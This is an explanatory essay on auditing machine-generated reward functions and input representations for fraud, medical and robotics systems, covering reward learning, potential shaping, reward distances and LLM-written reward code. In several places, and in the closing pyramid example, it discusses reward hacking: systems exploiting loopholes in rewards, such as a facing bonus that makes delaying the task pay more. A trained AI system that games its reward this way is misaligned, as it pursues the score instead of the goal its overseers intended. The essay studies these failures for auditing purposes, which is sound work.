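# Interpreting and auditing automatically generated reward functions and learned representations in high-stakes decision systems

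## Rewards, representations and what an audit asks of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by taking actions and receiving a number for each one. A rule called the reward function produces the number, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that earns the highest total. Traditionally a person wrote that rule. Many developers now generate it by fitting a neural network to human choices, inferring a goal from records of expert behaviour, or having a language model write the rule as code. Engineers also used to choose which facts about a patient, a borrower or a payment the system would receive, but now a neural network often turns the raw record into a list of numbers that nobody chose individually.

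When a high-stakes decision system refuses a payment or suggests a drug dose, a regulator, a court or the affected person may want to know what its makers trained it to pursue and what it could take into account. An audit is an organised way to find out. How much it can establish depends on what the makers can hand over, which is different for a trained network than for a formula that someone wrote.

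### A payment system as a loop

*Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* (Vimal and Wadhwa, 2021) describes a system, set up for Mastercard, that decides which card payments to block. The state is everything the system receives at a given moment, which includes the attributes of the waiting payment and two running figures for how often the system has recently declined genuine payments and approved fraudulent ones. The action is to approve or decline the payment. The system then receives a reward and the next payment, and the loop repeats until the episode ends after 500 payments. The policy is the trained rule that picks an action in each state.

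Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred payments later is multiplied by about 0.37.

The main part of the reward depends on L, the logarithm of the payment amount. The reward is 0.02L for approving a genuine payment and −0.02L for declining it, and −L for approving a fraudulent payment and L for declining it. The factor of 0.02 is used because the bank that issues a card keeps close to 2% of each payment and bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent. A smaller second term rewards a balance between the two running figures. Dividing this term by 8 gives both parts about the same maximum, which made training more stable.

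At its best, a hand-designed reward has few terms, named authors and stated reasons, as this one does, but it can still be wrong. Vimal and Wadhwa assume that the bank's utility is directly proportional to revenue, yet their logarithm gives a fraud of $10,000 only twice the weight of one of $100. They may have made a mistake or deliberately reduced the weight of large sums. Either way, a critic can point to the term and knows whom to ask.

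### The representation decides which cases look alike

A representation is a map φ from the raw case to the numbers that the policy receives. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at eBay in which the policy receives four risk scores from older fraud models. Two payments with the same four scores at the same checkpoint get the same treatment, however much they differ otherwise.

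*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) treats the map φ and the reward R as one object, the pair (φ, R), because together they determine the problem that training solves. Its system, LIMEN, generates both as code. The Mastercard reward illustrates this. If we count only its monetary part, assume payments of equal size and let p be the probability of fraud, declining earns pL − 0.02(1 − p)L on average, and approving earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Declining therefore earns more than approving whenever p exceeds 0.02/1.02, or roughly 2%.

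Suppose a reward function makes it best to decline any payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud, and the representation gives identical numbers to 1,000 payments, of which 30 are fraudulent. Their fraud rate is 3%, so the best policy declines all of them, including 970 genuine ones. If a new feature, such as the age of the buyer's account, splits them into 500 payments with 29 frauds and 500 with one, the best policy declines only the riskier 500, and 499 genuine payments go through. The reward is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the reward can work out the 2% threshold but not which payments exceed it.

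### Why people stop writing rewards by hand

Some goals are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver balances many aims at once and the exact trade-off between them is difficult to state. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that hand-written objectives can leave out something users care about, or contain a quirk that a system exploits to get high reward with harmful results.

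Better performance is the other motive for using generated rewards. The eBay team derived its hand-designed reward from a business rule that at least a share α of the money blocked should be fraudulent. Rearranging the rule gives a reward of (1 − α) for each fraudulent dollar blocked and −α for each genuine one, so with α = 0.6 the rewards are +0.4 and −0.6. A policy trained on this reward, set to catch 80% of fraudulent money, reached a precision (the share of blocked money that was fraudulent) of 69.65%. Policies trained on rewards from language models reached between 72.7% and 73.7%. The test set held only 825 frauds, so a gap of three or four points is only suggestive, but a company will still give up a formula it can explain for a gap of that size.

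### Four ways to generate a reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For payments, that behaviour could be the past decisions of skilled fraud analysts. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so an auditor can read the weights. If a neural network replaces the sum, the auditor has the network's weights and the demonstrations, but can learn little about the reward from either. Michaud and colleagues describe a car whose brake indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Even if every demonstration is correct, a reward learned from such drives may wrongly favour braking when the indicator is on, although the light is never the reason for braking. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed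 because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

Preference learning asks people to compare. An annotator looks at two outputs, or two stretches of behaviour, and picks the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. According to Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, such models commonly train on a loss from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

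P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a fraud analyst compares two logs of the same day. In log A, the system misses one large fraud. In log B, it catches that fraud but blocks forty more genuine buyers than in log A. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the analyst prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the analyst's choice, so it is 0.31 if the analyst picked A and 1.31 if the analyst picked B. If the analyst picked B, training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores.

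Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so a score on its own has no unit or zero point, and an auditor cannot read 2.0 as "good". The comparisons show that the analyst chose A, but not whether the analyst cared about the forty buyers or overlooked the fraud. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) identifies the opacity of the learned reward function as a key limitation of this training method.

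A language model can also write the reward as a program, an approach that the robotics system Eureka helped to establish. The model proposes candidates, a training run tests each one, and the results go into the next prompt. One of the eBay programs from 2025 is short enough to check by hand. It weights caught frauds, missed frauds and wrongly blocked payments by their dollar value, subtracts a tiny penalty for blocking payments under $50, and then divides the total by the dollar value, which cancels the weighting. A fraud caught at the first checkpoint therefore earns about 1.2 whether it is worth $5 or $5,000, although the company's stated objective counts dollars. The surrounding training code may restore the weighting, so an auditor would have to check it next. An auditor can find this possible mismatch in minutes by reading the program, but there is no comparable way to read a reward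 model's weights.

The prompts and the search log also matter. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a successor to the 2025 paper, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 40 rounds of ten candidates each and kept the best performer. A log of the rejected candidates would let an auditor reconstruct what the search selected for. The constants remain a weakness, since the team concedes in the 2025 paper that it is hard to say why particular values lead to particular results.

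The remaining route is to have a language model do the grading, following written instructions. These are often a rubric, a list of criteria with points, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) offers as a more interpretable alternative to preference-based methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as r = Σ wₖsₖ, the sum of each criterion's score times its weight. For example, a rubric for messages to blocked buyers might give 3 points for stating the reason, 2 for explaining how to appeal, and 1 for courtesy. A message that only states the reason would score 3, as would a courteous message that explains how to appeal but hides the reason. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) raises this objection to summed points in general. An auditor therefore needs the verdict on each criterion, since the total doesn't show which ones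 were met.

The verdicts come from a neural network, too. *Autorubric* (2026) calls such rewards interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. In its experiment, the number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 after training. A check with fresh responses and a different grading model also showed improvement, but could not determine how much of the gain depended on the original grader.

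| Route | What an auditor can inspect | What stays hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Weights, demonstrations | Which of several fitting rewards is the right one |
| Preference learning | Weights, comparisons | Why people chose as they did |
| Code from a language model | Program, prompts, search log | Why the constants have their values |
| Grading by a language model | Instructions, written verdicts | Whether another grader would agree |

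Developers can combine the routes. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward from expert demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but has a language model write it as code.

### Interpretability, explanation, auditability and accountability

Michaud and colleagues give two reasons to inspect the reward, even though the policy makes the decisions. They argue that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it, and that bad behaviour alone does not reveal whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Their argument is strongest for rewards that someone can read, because a reward model with billions of weights may be no simpler than the policy it trains.

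Interpretability is how well a person can understand what a function computes and why it gives a certain output. An explanation is an account of this, and it is faithful if it describes what the system actually computes. The 2026 eBay program contains a readable function and an unfaithful explanation of it. For payments that an older system had blocked, where nobody can observe whether fraud would have occurred, the program compares a risk score with a threshold. The generated comment at the top reads "reward blocking only above threshold", but the code further down adds a flat 0.5 for every block at the first checkpoint, so a reader who trusted the comment would be wrong about who gets blocked. For example, blocking a guest buyer with a score of 0.30, under the guest threshold of 0.45, gives a reward of 0.5, while passing the buyer gives 0.27, before a weight that multiplies both.

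Auditability is how far an independent party can check a system against a stated standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, stress that a system need not be transparent or explainable to be auditable. A company might use a reward model that nobody can interpret, yet keep records of every version, comparison and decision. An outside auditor could then test whether wrongful blocks stay under an agreed limit for each group of buyers. If the company instead used a four-term formula and kept it secret, it could interpret the formula easily, but outsiders could not check it. Access also limits how sure an auditor can be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest relies on a short engagement with black-box queries and limited internal information, while more confident conclusions require months of work,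 internal documents and staff interviews.

Accountability requires a person or institution to answer for the system to a body that can judge the answer. *Follow the Norm* (2026) draws on this idea to defend explanations that a model writes after the fact. It argues that because the body judges the account it is given, even an unfaithful rationale is usable evidence of the norms a model applies. That is reasonable when the question is which norms the model applies, but such a rationale is a poor basis for settling why a particular buyer's payment failed, as the eBay comment shows.

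A clean audit also doesn't establish who is accountable for a system's decisions. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes auditability as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use. The eBay program sets its threshold at 0.70 for established buyers and 0.45 for guests, and anyone can read those two numbers. But if a company deployed the program as printed, a guest could not learn from it who had judged the difference acceptable. A language model chose the values with a table of fraud rates in its prompt, and the search kept them because the resulting policy performed well. Qu and colleagues themselves call for human review and a path to redress in any deployment.

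*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document to fill this gap. It records who deployed the system, why they chose these metrics, how they scaled the terms, how affected people can contest a decision, and what changed between versions and why. The law may require some of this information from regulated companies. Hand-designed rewards need the same record, because someone who later finds only the formula 0.02 × log(amount) in a code repository can't tell that 0.02 came from a bank's fee.

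## Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

Two reward functions can give different numbers at every step and still train the same behaviour. A term in a reward function that looks alarming may therefore be harmless, and good behaviour is only weak evidence that a system learned the right goal.

### A corridor where the goal looks punished

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with three places in a row, A, B and the goal, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. The true reward is 1 for stepping from B to the goal and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight from A to the goal has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

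Now give each place a number Φ, its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where s is the place the system leaves and s′ the place it enters. This operation is potential shaping. If the potentials of A, B and the goal are 0, 5 and 0, the new rewards are:

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = +4.5
- B to the goal: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, although a reader of these two numbers would think that the goal is punished and that the system should stop at B. Other routes keep their returns too. Going back from B to A now gives a reward of −5, so the detour A, B, A, B, goal earns 0.729 under either reward function. Waiting at B gives −0.5 per step, so if a system waits there forever, the discounted penalties cancel the 4.5 and its return is 0, as it would be under the true reward.

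The added terms cancel along the way. Over an episode of T steps they sum to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The system gains the potential of each place when it arrives and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves, so the two cancel. The term for the last state disappears if its potential is zero, or if the episode never ends and γᵀ approaches zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. For example, every policy that starts at B loses 5, so their ranking stays the same.

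In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result and a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to such additions. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives a bonus of 4.5 for each arrival at B and subtracts nothing for leaving. The direct walk then earns 5.4, while pacing between A and B forever earns about 23.7.

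*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that evaluates images. Even if those evaluations are wrong, the order of policies stays the same, provided that every state in which an episode can end has a potential of zero. Without that condition, the order can change. If the corridor had a second exit at A with a potential of 10, leaving through it would earn 9, more than walking to the goal would.

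Reward functions that rank policies the same way can still lead to different training runs. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial value estimates, and that shifting the potential can change how fast a system learns. Two equivalent rewards can therefore produce different policies if training stops early.

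### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

When an algorithm infers a reward from people's behaviour, nobody chooses the potential function, so the algorithm can return any version of the reward that fits the behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how precisely each kind of data could determine the reward if the data were unlimited. A reward is partially identifiable if several candidates would still fit unlimited data.

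| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The policy of an expert who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| The policy of an expert who chooses better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping that is equal at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
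| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible steps |

The corridor shows why comparing fragments is more informative than comparing whole episodes. Comparing complete walks from A cannot separate the true reward from the shaped one, because every walk has the same return under both. But an annotator could compare the step from A to B with the step from B to the goal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they would prefer the step to the goal 73% of the time with the true reward and about 0.02% of the time with the shaped one.

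Noisy comparisons reveal more about the scores than error-free ones. If an annotator always prefers log A to log B, we learn only the order of their scores, and the gap could be 0.1 or 10. If the same annotator chooses A in 73% of repeated trials, the formula gives a gap of 1. This depends on people making mistakes in the way the formula assumes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisy in just that way. Jenner and Gleave (2022) also note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that human feedback may already be shaped, because people may judge fragments by progress. The step from A to B would then look better to the annotator than its true reward of 0.

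Comparisons don't set a zero point for a reward model's scores. For text, they usually pair two answers to the same prompt, so an answer that scores 2 on one prompt may not be better than an answer that scores 1 on another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes to address this by collecting extra labels that place individual answers relative to two fixed thresholds. An auditor needs labels of this kind to tell whether an answer is acceptable, and not merely better than the one it was compared with.

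If two reward functions produce the same behaviour, they also produce the same demonstrations, so neither more demonstrations nor a better algorithm can tell them apart from the data alone (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Researchers get a single answer by adding a convention, such as fixing the reward of one reference action at zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes one reward that fits, the logarithm of the policy itself. If an analyst approves a certain kind of payment 90% of the time, this reward is −0.11 for approving it and −2.30 for declining. It reproduces the analyst's behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the analyst approves or declines a payment. Because the weights from inverse reinforcement learning depend on the convention, anyone interpreting them needs to know which one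 was used.

This ambiguity matters when conditions change. It doesn't matter if the system only has to repeat the same behaviour in the same environment, because most of the remaining candidate rewards then have the same best policy. Suppose a treatment works half the time, and the true reward is 3 for recovery and −1 for relapse, an average of 1. A reward with the two numbers swapped has the same average, so demonstrations that depend only on averages cannot rule it out. If the treatment improves and works 90% of the time, its average rises to 2.6 under the true reward but falls to −0.6 under the swapped one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learned reward can depend on the outcome of an action, and the data determine only the average over outcomes, the reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment has different odds.

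In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) simulate a person, Alice, who assigns values to three objects on a road, and an algorithm that estimates how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so it is still unclear which policy she prefers. Choosing the midpoint, 0.20, limits the possible error to 0.82, while picking an arbitrary reward that fits could double that maximum. The example is tiny and the algorithm has an exact model of how the road works. Still, most current methods return one reward and no range, whereas an audit report could state such a range for a question that matters.

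In practice, reward models also differ because training data are limited. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons gave the same answer different scores, with an average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about two points. Constant offsets between the models could not explain the disagreement. So an auditor who finds that two models' scores differ widely cannot assume that the difference is harmless.

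### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor test, since the true and shaped rewards in the corridor would look very different. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores potential shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

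Here S and S′ are states and U is an action, all drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, which removes the potentials. The last term removes any constant. If the three places in the corridor are equally likely to be drawn, the true and the shaped reward both become 0.2 for A to B and 0.57 for B to the goal. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and computes √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

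The distance between two reward functions can show that they differ even when they lead to the same behaviour. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two hand-designed rewards that had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded. The distance between them was 0.27, and their best policies differed when the floor was slippery, because one reward included a cliff to avoid.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy and a reward together from demonstrations. In a maze experiment, two AIRL policies reached the goal about as well as policies trained on the true reward, with average returns of −5.4 and −5.1 against −5.2. Someone who had watched only these AIRL policies would have approved both of the learned rewards. But when new policies were trained from scratch on those rewards, the returns fell to −27 and −31. The distances of the two rewards from the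 true one were 0.57 and 0.78, compared with 0.07 for a reward learned from preferences, which trained a good policy.

Later distances correct weaknesses in EPIC. Its averages include moves that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is unreliable on these moves because its training data never contained them, and proposes DARD, a distance that uses moves closer to what is physically possible. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment. It also proves upper and lower bounds on regret, the true return lost by following the wrong reward. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

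These distances need careful interpretation outside small environments. In STARC's tests on a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the candidates correctly, but an auditor could not have used them to set a pass mark. Gaps in the data are another limit. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, of which a system that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their own distance, SRRD, tolerates such gaps better, and their tests include the hospital database MIMIC-IV, which records only what clinicians did. They also consider STARC too computationally demanding for large problems, although the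 STARC paper describes it as easy to compute.

All these distances compare two rewards, so an auditor can use them to check a learned reward only if the correct reward is available. Benchmarks supply it, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available elsewhere. If it were, the company would have had little reason to learn one. They suggest comparing models built with different methods and trusting the larger clusters of similar rewards. This agreement is weak evidence when the models learned from the same biased comparisons, because they may share the same mistake. The distances are more dependable for measuring how far a retrained reward model has moved from the previously approved version. This doesn't require the true reward, and it shows an auditor where to look again.

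### Why a low test error is not enough

Most developers evaluate a reward model on comparisons held back from training. This measures errors on typical cases, but a policy that maximises the reward favours the highest-scoring cases, including those where the reward model is wrong.

Suppose a system must choose one of 1,000 treatment plans, which appear equally often in the test data. The best plan is worth 1 and the worst 0. A reward model scores every plan correctly except the worst, which it scores 2. Its average error is only 0.002, yet the policy that maximises its score always picks the worst plan. For a model to rank the worst plan above the best, its errors on the two must add up to at least 1. Each plan makes up a thousandth of the data, so an average error below 0.001 would rule out this failure. If the best and worst plans each made up only a millionth of the data, the average error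 would have to be below 0.000001.

So a small error does give a guarantee if the test data cover everything the policy might do and the error is small enough for the rarest relevant case. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures coverage: it is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the test data. In an environment with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 4,096. With ‖R‖ = 1, the distance would have to be below one millionth to guarantee a regret of less than 1. Real regret is usually far smaller than this worst case, but the formula offers little comfort for a hospital or a bank, where the number of possible states is vastly larger.

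The maze experiment included a reward designed to exploit the problem. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes and 0.017 on random walks, where it was smaller than that of any learned reward. Policies trained on it had a return of −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when measured on a mixture of expert and random moves, which got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

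High accuracy can also fail in the opposite way. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a language model extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write, which leaves a very weak training signal. In their experiments, which used another reward model in place of human judgement, a perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores improved the language model less than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of pairs correctly. The comparison covers a few training epochs, and with longer training the less accurate reward models are more exposed to reward hacking.

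Razin and colleagues also measured reward models' accuracy separately on benchmark answers and on answers from the policy in training. One model scored 76% on the benchmark and 59% on the policy's answers, while another scored 63% and 66%. Models like the first trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The best reward model also varied with the language model being trained. A benchmark score is therefore of little use to an auditor without a test on the deployed policy's outputs, and the auditor has to repeat that test when the policy changes.

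### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many rewards are equivalent, an auditor may as well read the simplest. Jenner and Gleave turned this idea into a procedure with three steps. One first decides which rewards count as equivalent, and they chose those that differ by potential shaping. A small network then searches for the potential that minimises a cost:

minimise over Φ: J(r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

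A sparsity cost averages the absolute size of the rewards, so it favours versions that are mostly zeros. A smoothness cost averages the change in reward from one step to the next. The last step is to plot the result. The procedure only needs to query the reward, so it works on a network whose weights are secret. Other tools, such as saliency maps, can also use the simplified version.

In ten-by-ten grids, the pair disguised simple rewards with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials, and then recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from simulated preferences remained noisy after the same recovery process. The goal was often a little easier to see, but the plots were still hard to understand. Rewards from AIRL were even further from the true rewards, and no potential could make them match. In mountain car, a standard test in which a car must build up speed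 to climb a hill, learned rewards became simpler but kept much of their noise.

The method could clean up shaped versions of the true reward, so the noise it could not remove from the learned ones was probably real error. A plot that is still noisy after simplification is therefore a reason to doubt the reward model, although it doesn't show what the model should have learned.

A clean plot is less conclusive. In the corridor, shaping the true reward with potentials of 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the goal gives both steps of the direct walk a reward of exactly zero. The only remaining information about the goal is in small penalties for waiting or turning back. If only the two direct steps are plotted, this is the sparsest equivalent reward possible, and its plot is blank. The choice of which moves to plot matters as much as the cost function, and the simplest equivalent reward may not be the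 one anyone had in mind. The method also relies on plots of small environments, so it is hard to apply to a reward model that scores text or patient records.

### Hand-designed rewards are not unique either

All this applies equally to rewards that people write. In the monetary part of the Mastercard reward, approving a genuine payment earns 0.02L and declining it costs the same. One could add 0.02L to both outcomes, so that approving earns 0.04L and declining earns 0. If the system's decisions do not affect which payments arrive, this would not change the ranking of policies, but a critic might complain that the new formula has no penalty for declining genuine payments. Gleave and colleagues found rewards that were equivalent despite looking different, and two of them were hand-designed.

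Someone can rearrange a written reward formula on paper and see that the new version is equivalent. With a learned reward, an auditor must estimate the equivalent versions from samples. Neither kind of reward comes with proof that it matches what its makers wanted.

Some generated rewards are easier to check than a careless manual bonus. If every added term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, an auditor can ignore those terms and read only the original reward, no matter who or what produced the potential. But developers have to impose that form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote rewards without having to follow it and included penalties for standing still, so nothing guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same.

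## Rewards and inputs written as code by a language model

A person can read every line of a reward function written by a language model and may still not know what a system trained on it will do. The behaviour that yields the most reward also depends on the discount factor, the episode length, and any code that changes the reward afterwards.

### The search loop

In the search loop, the language model revises the reward programs whose trained policies score best on a separate success measure, such as the share of episodes in which a robot opens a door.

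In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward, and asked it to write reward programs. For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds, and GPT-4 wrote 16 programs per round, for a total of 400. The tests covered 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. The team reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other), which is 83%. The comparison also favors Eureka by setting the best of 400 programs against a single human reward per task, although the training settings suited the human rewards.

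Eureka's main innovation was feedback on individual reward terms. Each program had to return its terms separately as well as their total. The system recorded the value of every term at several points in training and included these values in the next prompt, so that GPT-4 could, for example, rescale a term that had stayed near zero. Without this feedback, the average score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%. The same record would help an auditor see which terms changed during training, though a term can grow without influencing the result.

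Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that performed much better than the human ones were negatively correlated with them. Potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look different, so a low correlation doesn't prove that two rewards encode different goals. But when the correlation is low, an auditor who knows the human reward can't assume that the generated one works similarly.

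Someone still has to supply the success measure, and the search selects rewards that score well on it. Eureka's best reward for a humanoid robot made it run fast. When a person instead described in words what to improve, the new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. An auditor should therefore read the success measure before the reward.

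### LIMEN writes the inputs as well

Eureka left the policy's inputs unchanged, but LIMEN (2026) has a language model write code for both the inputs and the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a list of the simulator's variables and writes one function that turns them into at most 512 numbers for the policy and another that computes the reward. Its instructions include a warning to avoid reward hacking. LIMEN trains three policies on each pair of functions and scores the pair by the policies' average success rate. A search has 30 rounds, with one new pair in each.

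To keep the search from settling on one design too early, LIMEN sorts the pairs into a grid by the number of inputs and the size of the reward program, and keeps the best pair in each cell. The next prompt contains one pair from the grid for the model to improve, along with other strong pairs and recent failures. On one task, 30 pairs that the model wrote without this feedback had an average success rate of 2.1%, while the search reached 97%.

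The tests consisted of three puzzles on a grid and two simulated robots, a four-legged one that must keep its balance when pushed and an arm that must follow a moving target. Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches in which the model could write only the reward or only the inputs. When it wrote only the reward, the inputs still lacked necessary information, and success was 19% on the second puzzle and 1% on the third (another passage of the paper gives 2% and 4%). When it wrote only the inputs, the reward gave the arm too little guidance, and success was 0%. Writing both gave 99% on the second puzzle, 85% on the third and 45% with the arm. The arm did better, at 70%, when the model wrote only the reward, and the team suspects that the generated inputs were too complex.

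Scores from the search can overstate how well a pair works. The arm's winning pair scored 67% during the search, but only 45% when the team retrained it with ten new random seeds. A search that picks the best of 30 candidates after three training runs each will partly select for luck. Results also varied a lot between searches. On the hardest puzzle, two of the five searches found pairs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%.

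The winning programs can produce many inputs that repeat the same information. In the easiest puzzle, which is to pick up a blue pyramid on a nine-by-nine grid, the policy receives 174 inputs. Of these, 147 describe the 49 squares around the agent, giving each square's object, its colour, and whether it contains the pyramid. The pyramid's position also appears as coordinates, an offset, a distance and four directions. Jaswal and colleagues call such sets of inputs unnecessarily large and suggest that the score should penalise the number of inputs. The repetition also makes it harder to limit the information a policy receives. Deleting the pyramid's coordinates would remove almost no information, because the other inputs still show where it is.

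The four-legged robot has 98 inputs and a reward with 14 terms. Three of the inputs give the force of the current push, and a fourth indicates whether a push is under way. The force is available in the simulator because the simulator applies the push, but a real robot might have no sensor that measures it. A policy that relied on these inputs could fail on a real robot even if the program had no errors. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that LIMEN uses simulator information that may not be available in the real world.

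Some of the 14 terms also matter less than they appear to. Deleting the penalty of 20 for falling would probably change little, although a reader might take it for the main safety term. A robot that stands upright on the right spot earns about 11 per step from the other terms, so the penalty is worth less than two steps of standing. Falling also ends the episode, and with a discount factor of 0.97, the robot then misses rewards worth up to 11.2/0.03, or about 370. The robot therefore has a strong incentive not to fall, but nearly all of it comes from the terms for standing well.

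The description of a program can also differ from the program. The paper's summary of this reward defines the progress term as twice the distance the robot has moved closer to its starting point. The printed code multiplies that distance by 40 and caps the result before doubling it, so one centimetre of progress is worth 0.8 instead of the 0.02 implied by the summary.

The five main searches took about 11 hours on one graphics processor and cost $17.50 in language-model fees. They produced 150 pairs of programs at about 12 cents in fees per pair, far less than it would cost to pay someone to read one carefully.

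### A bonus that makes waiting worthwhile

The reward for the blue pyramid has only five terms:

| Term | Reward | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 10 | When it picks up the pyramid |
| Approach | 0.5 per square | When it moves closer (−0.5 when it moves away) |
| Adjacency | 0.5 | When it arrives next to the pyramid |
| Facing | 1.0 | At every step with the pyramid directly in front of it |
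| Step penalty | −0.005 | At every step |

An episode lasts at most 80 steps, and γ is 0.99. Each term seems sensible, since an agent has to approach the pyramid and face it before picking it up. But the facing bonus, as printed, has no condition that limits it to the moment when the agent turns towards the pyramid, while the adjacency bonus has a similar condition.

Suppose the agent is already facing the pyramid, and that the episode ends when it picks the pyramid up. It can do so now or first wait for one step:

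- Picking it up now: 10 − 0.005 ≈ 10.0
- Waiting one step: (1.0 − 0.005) + 0.99 × 9.995 ≈ 10.9

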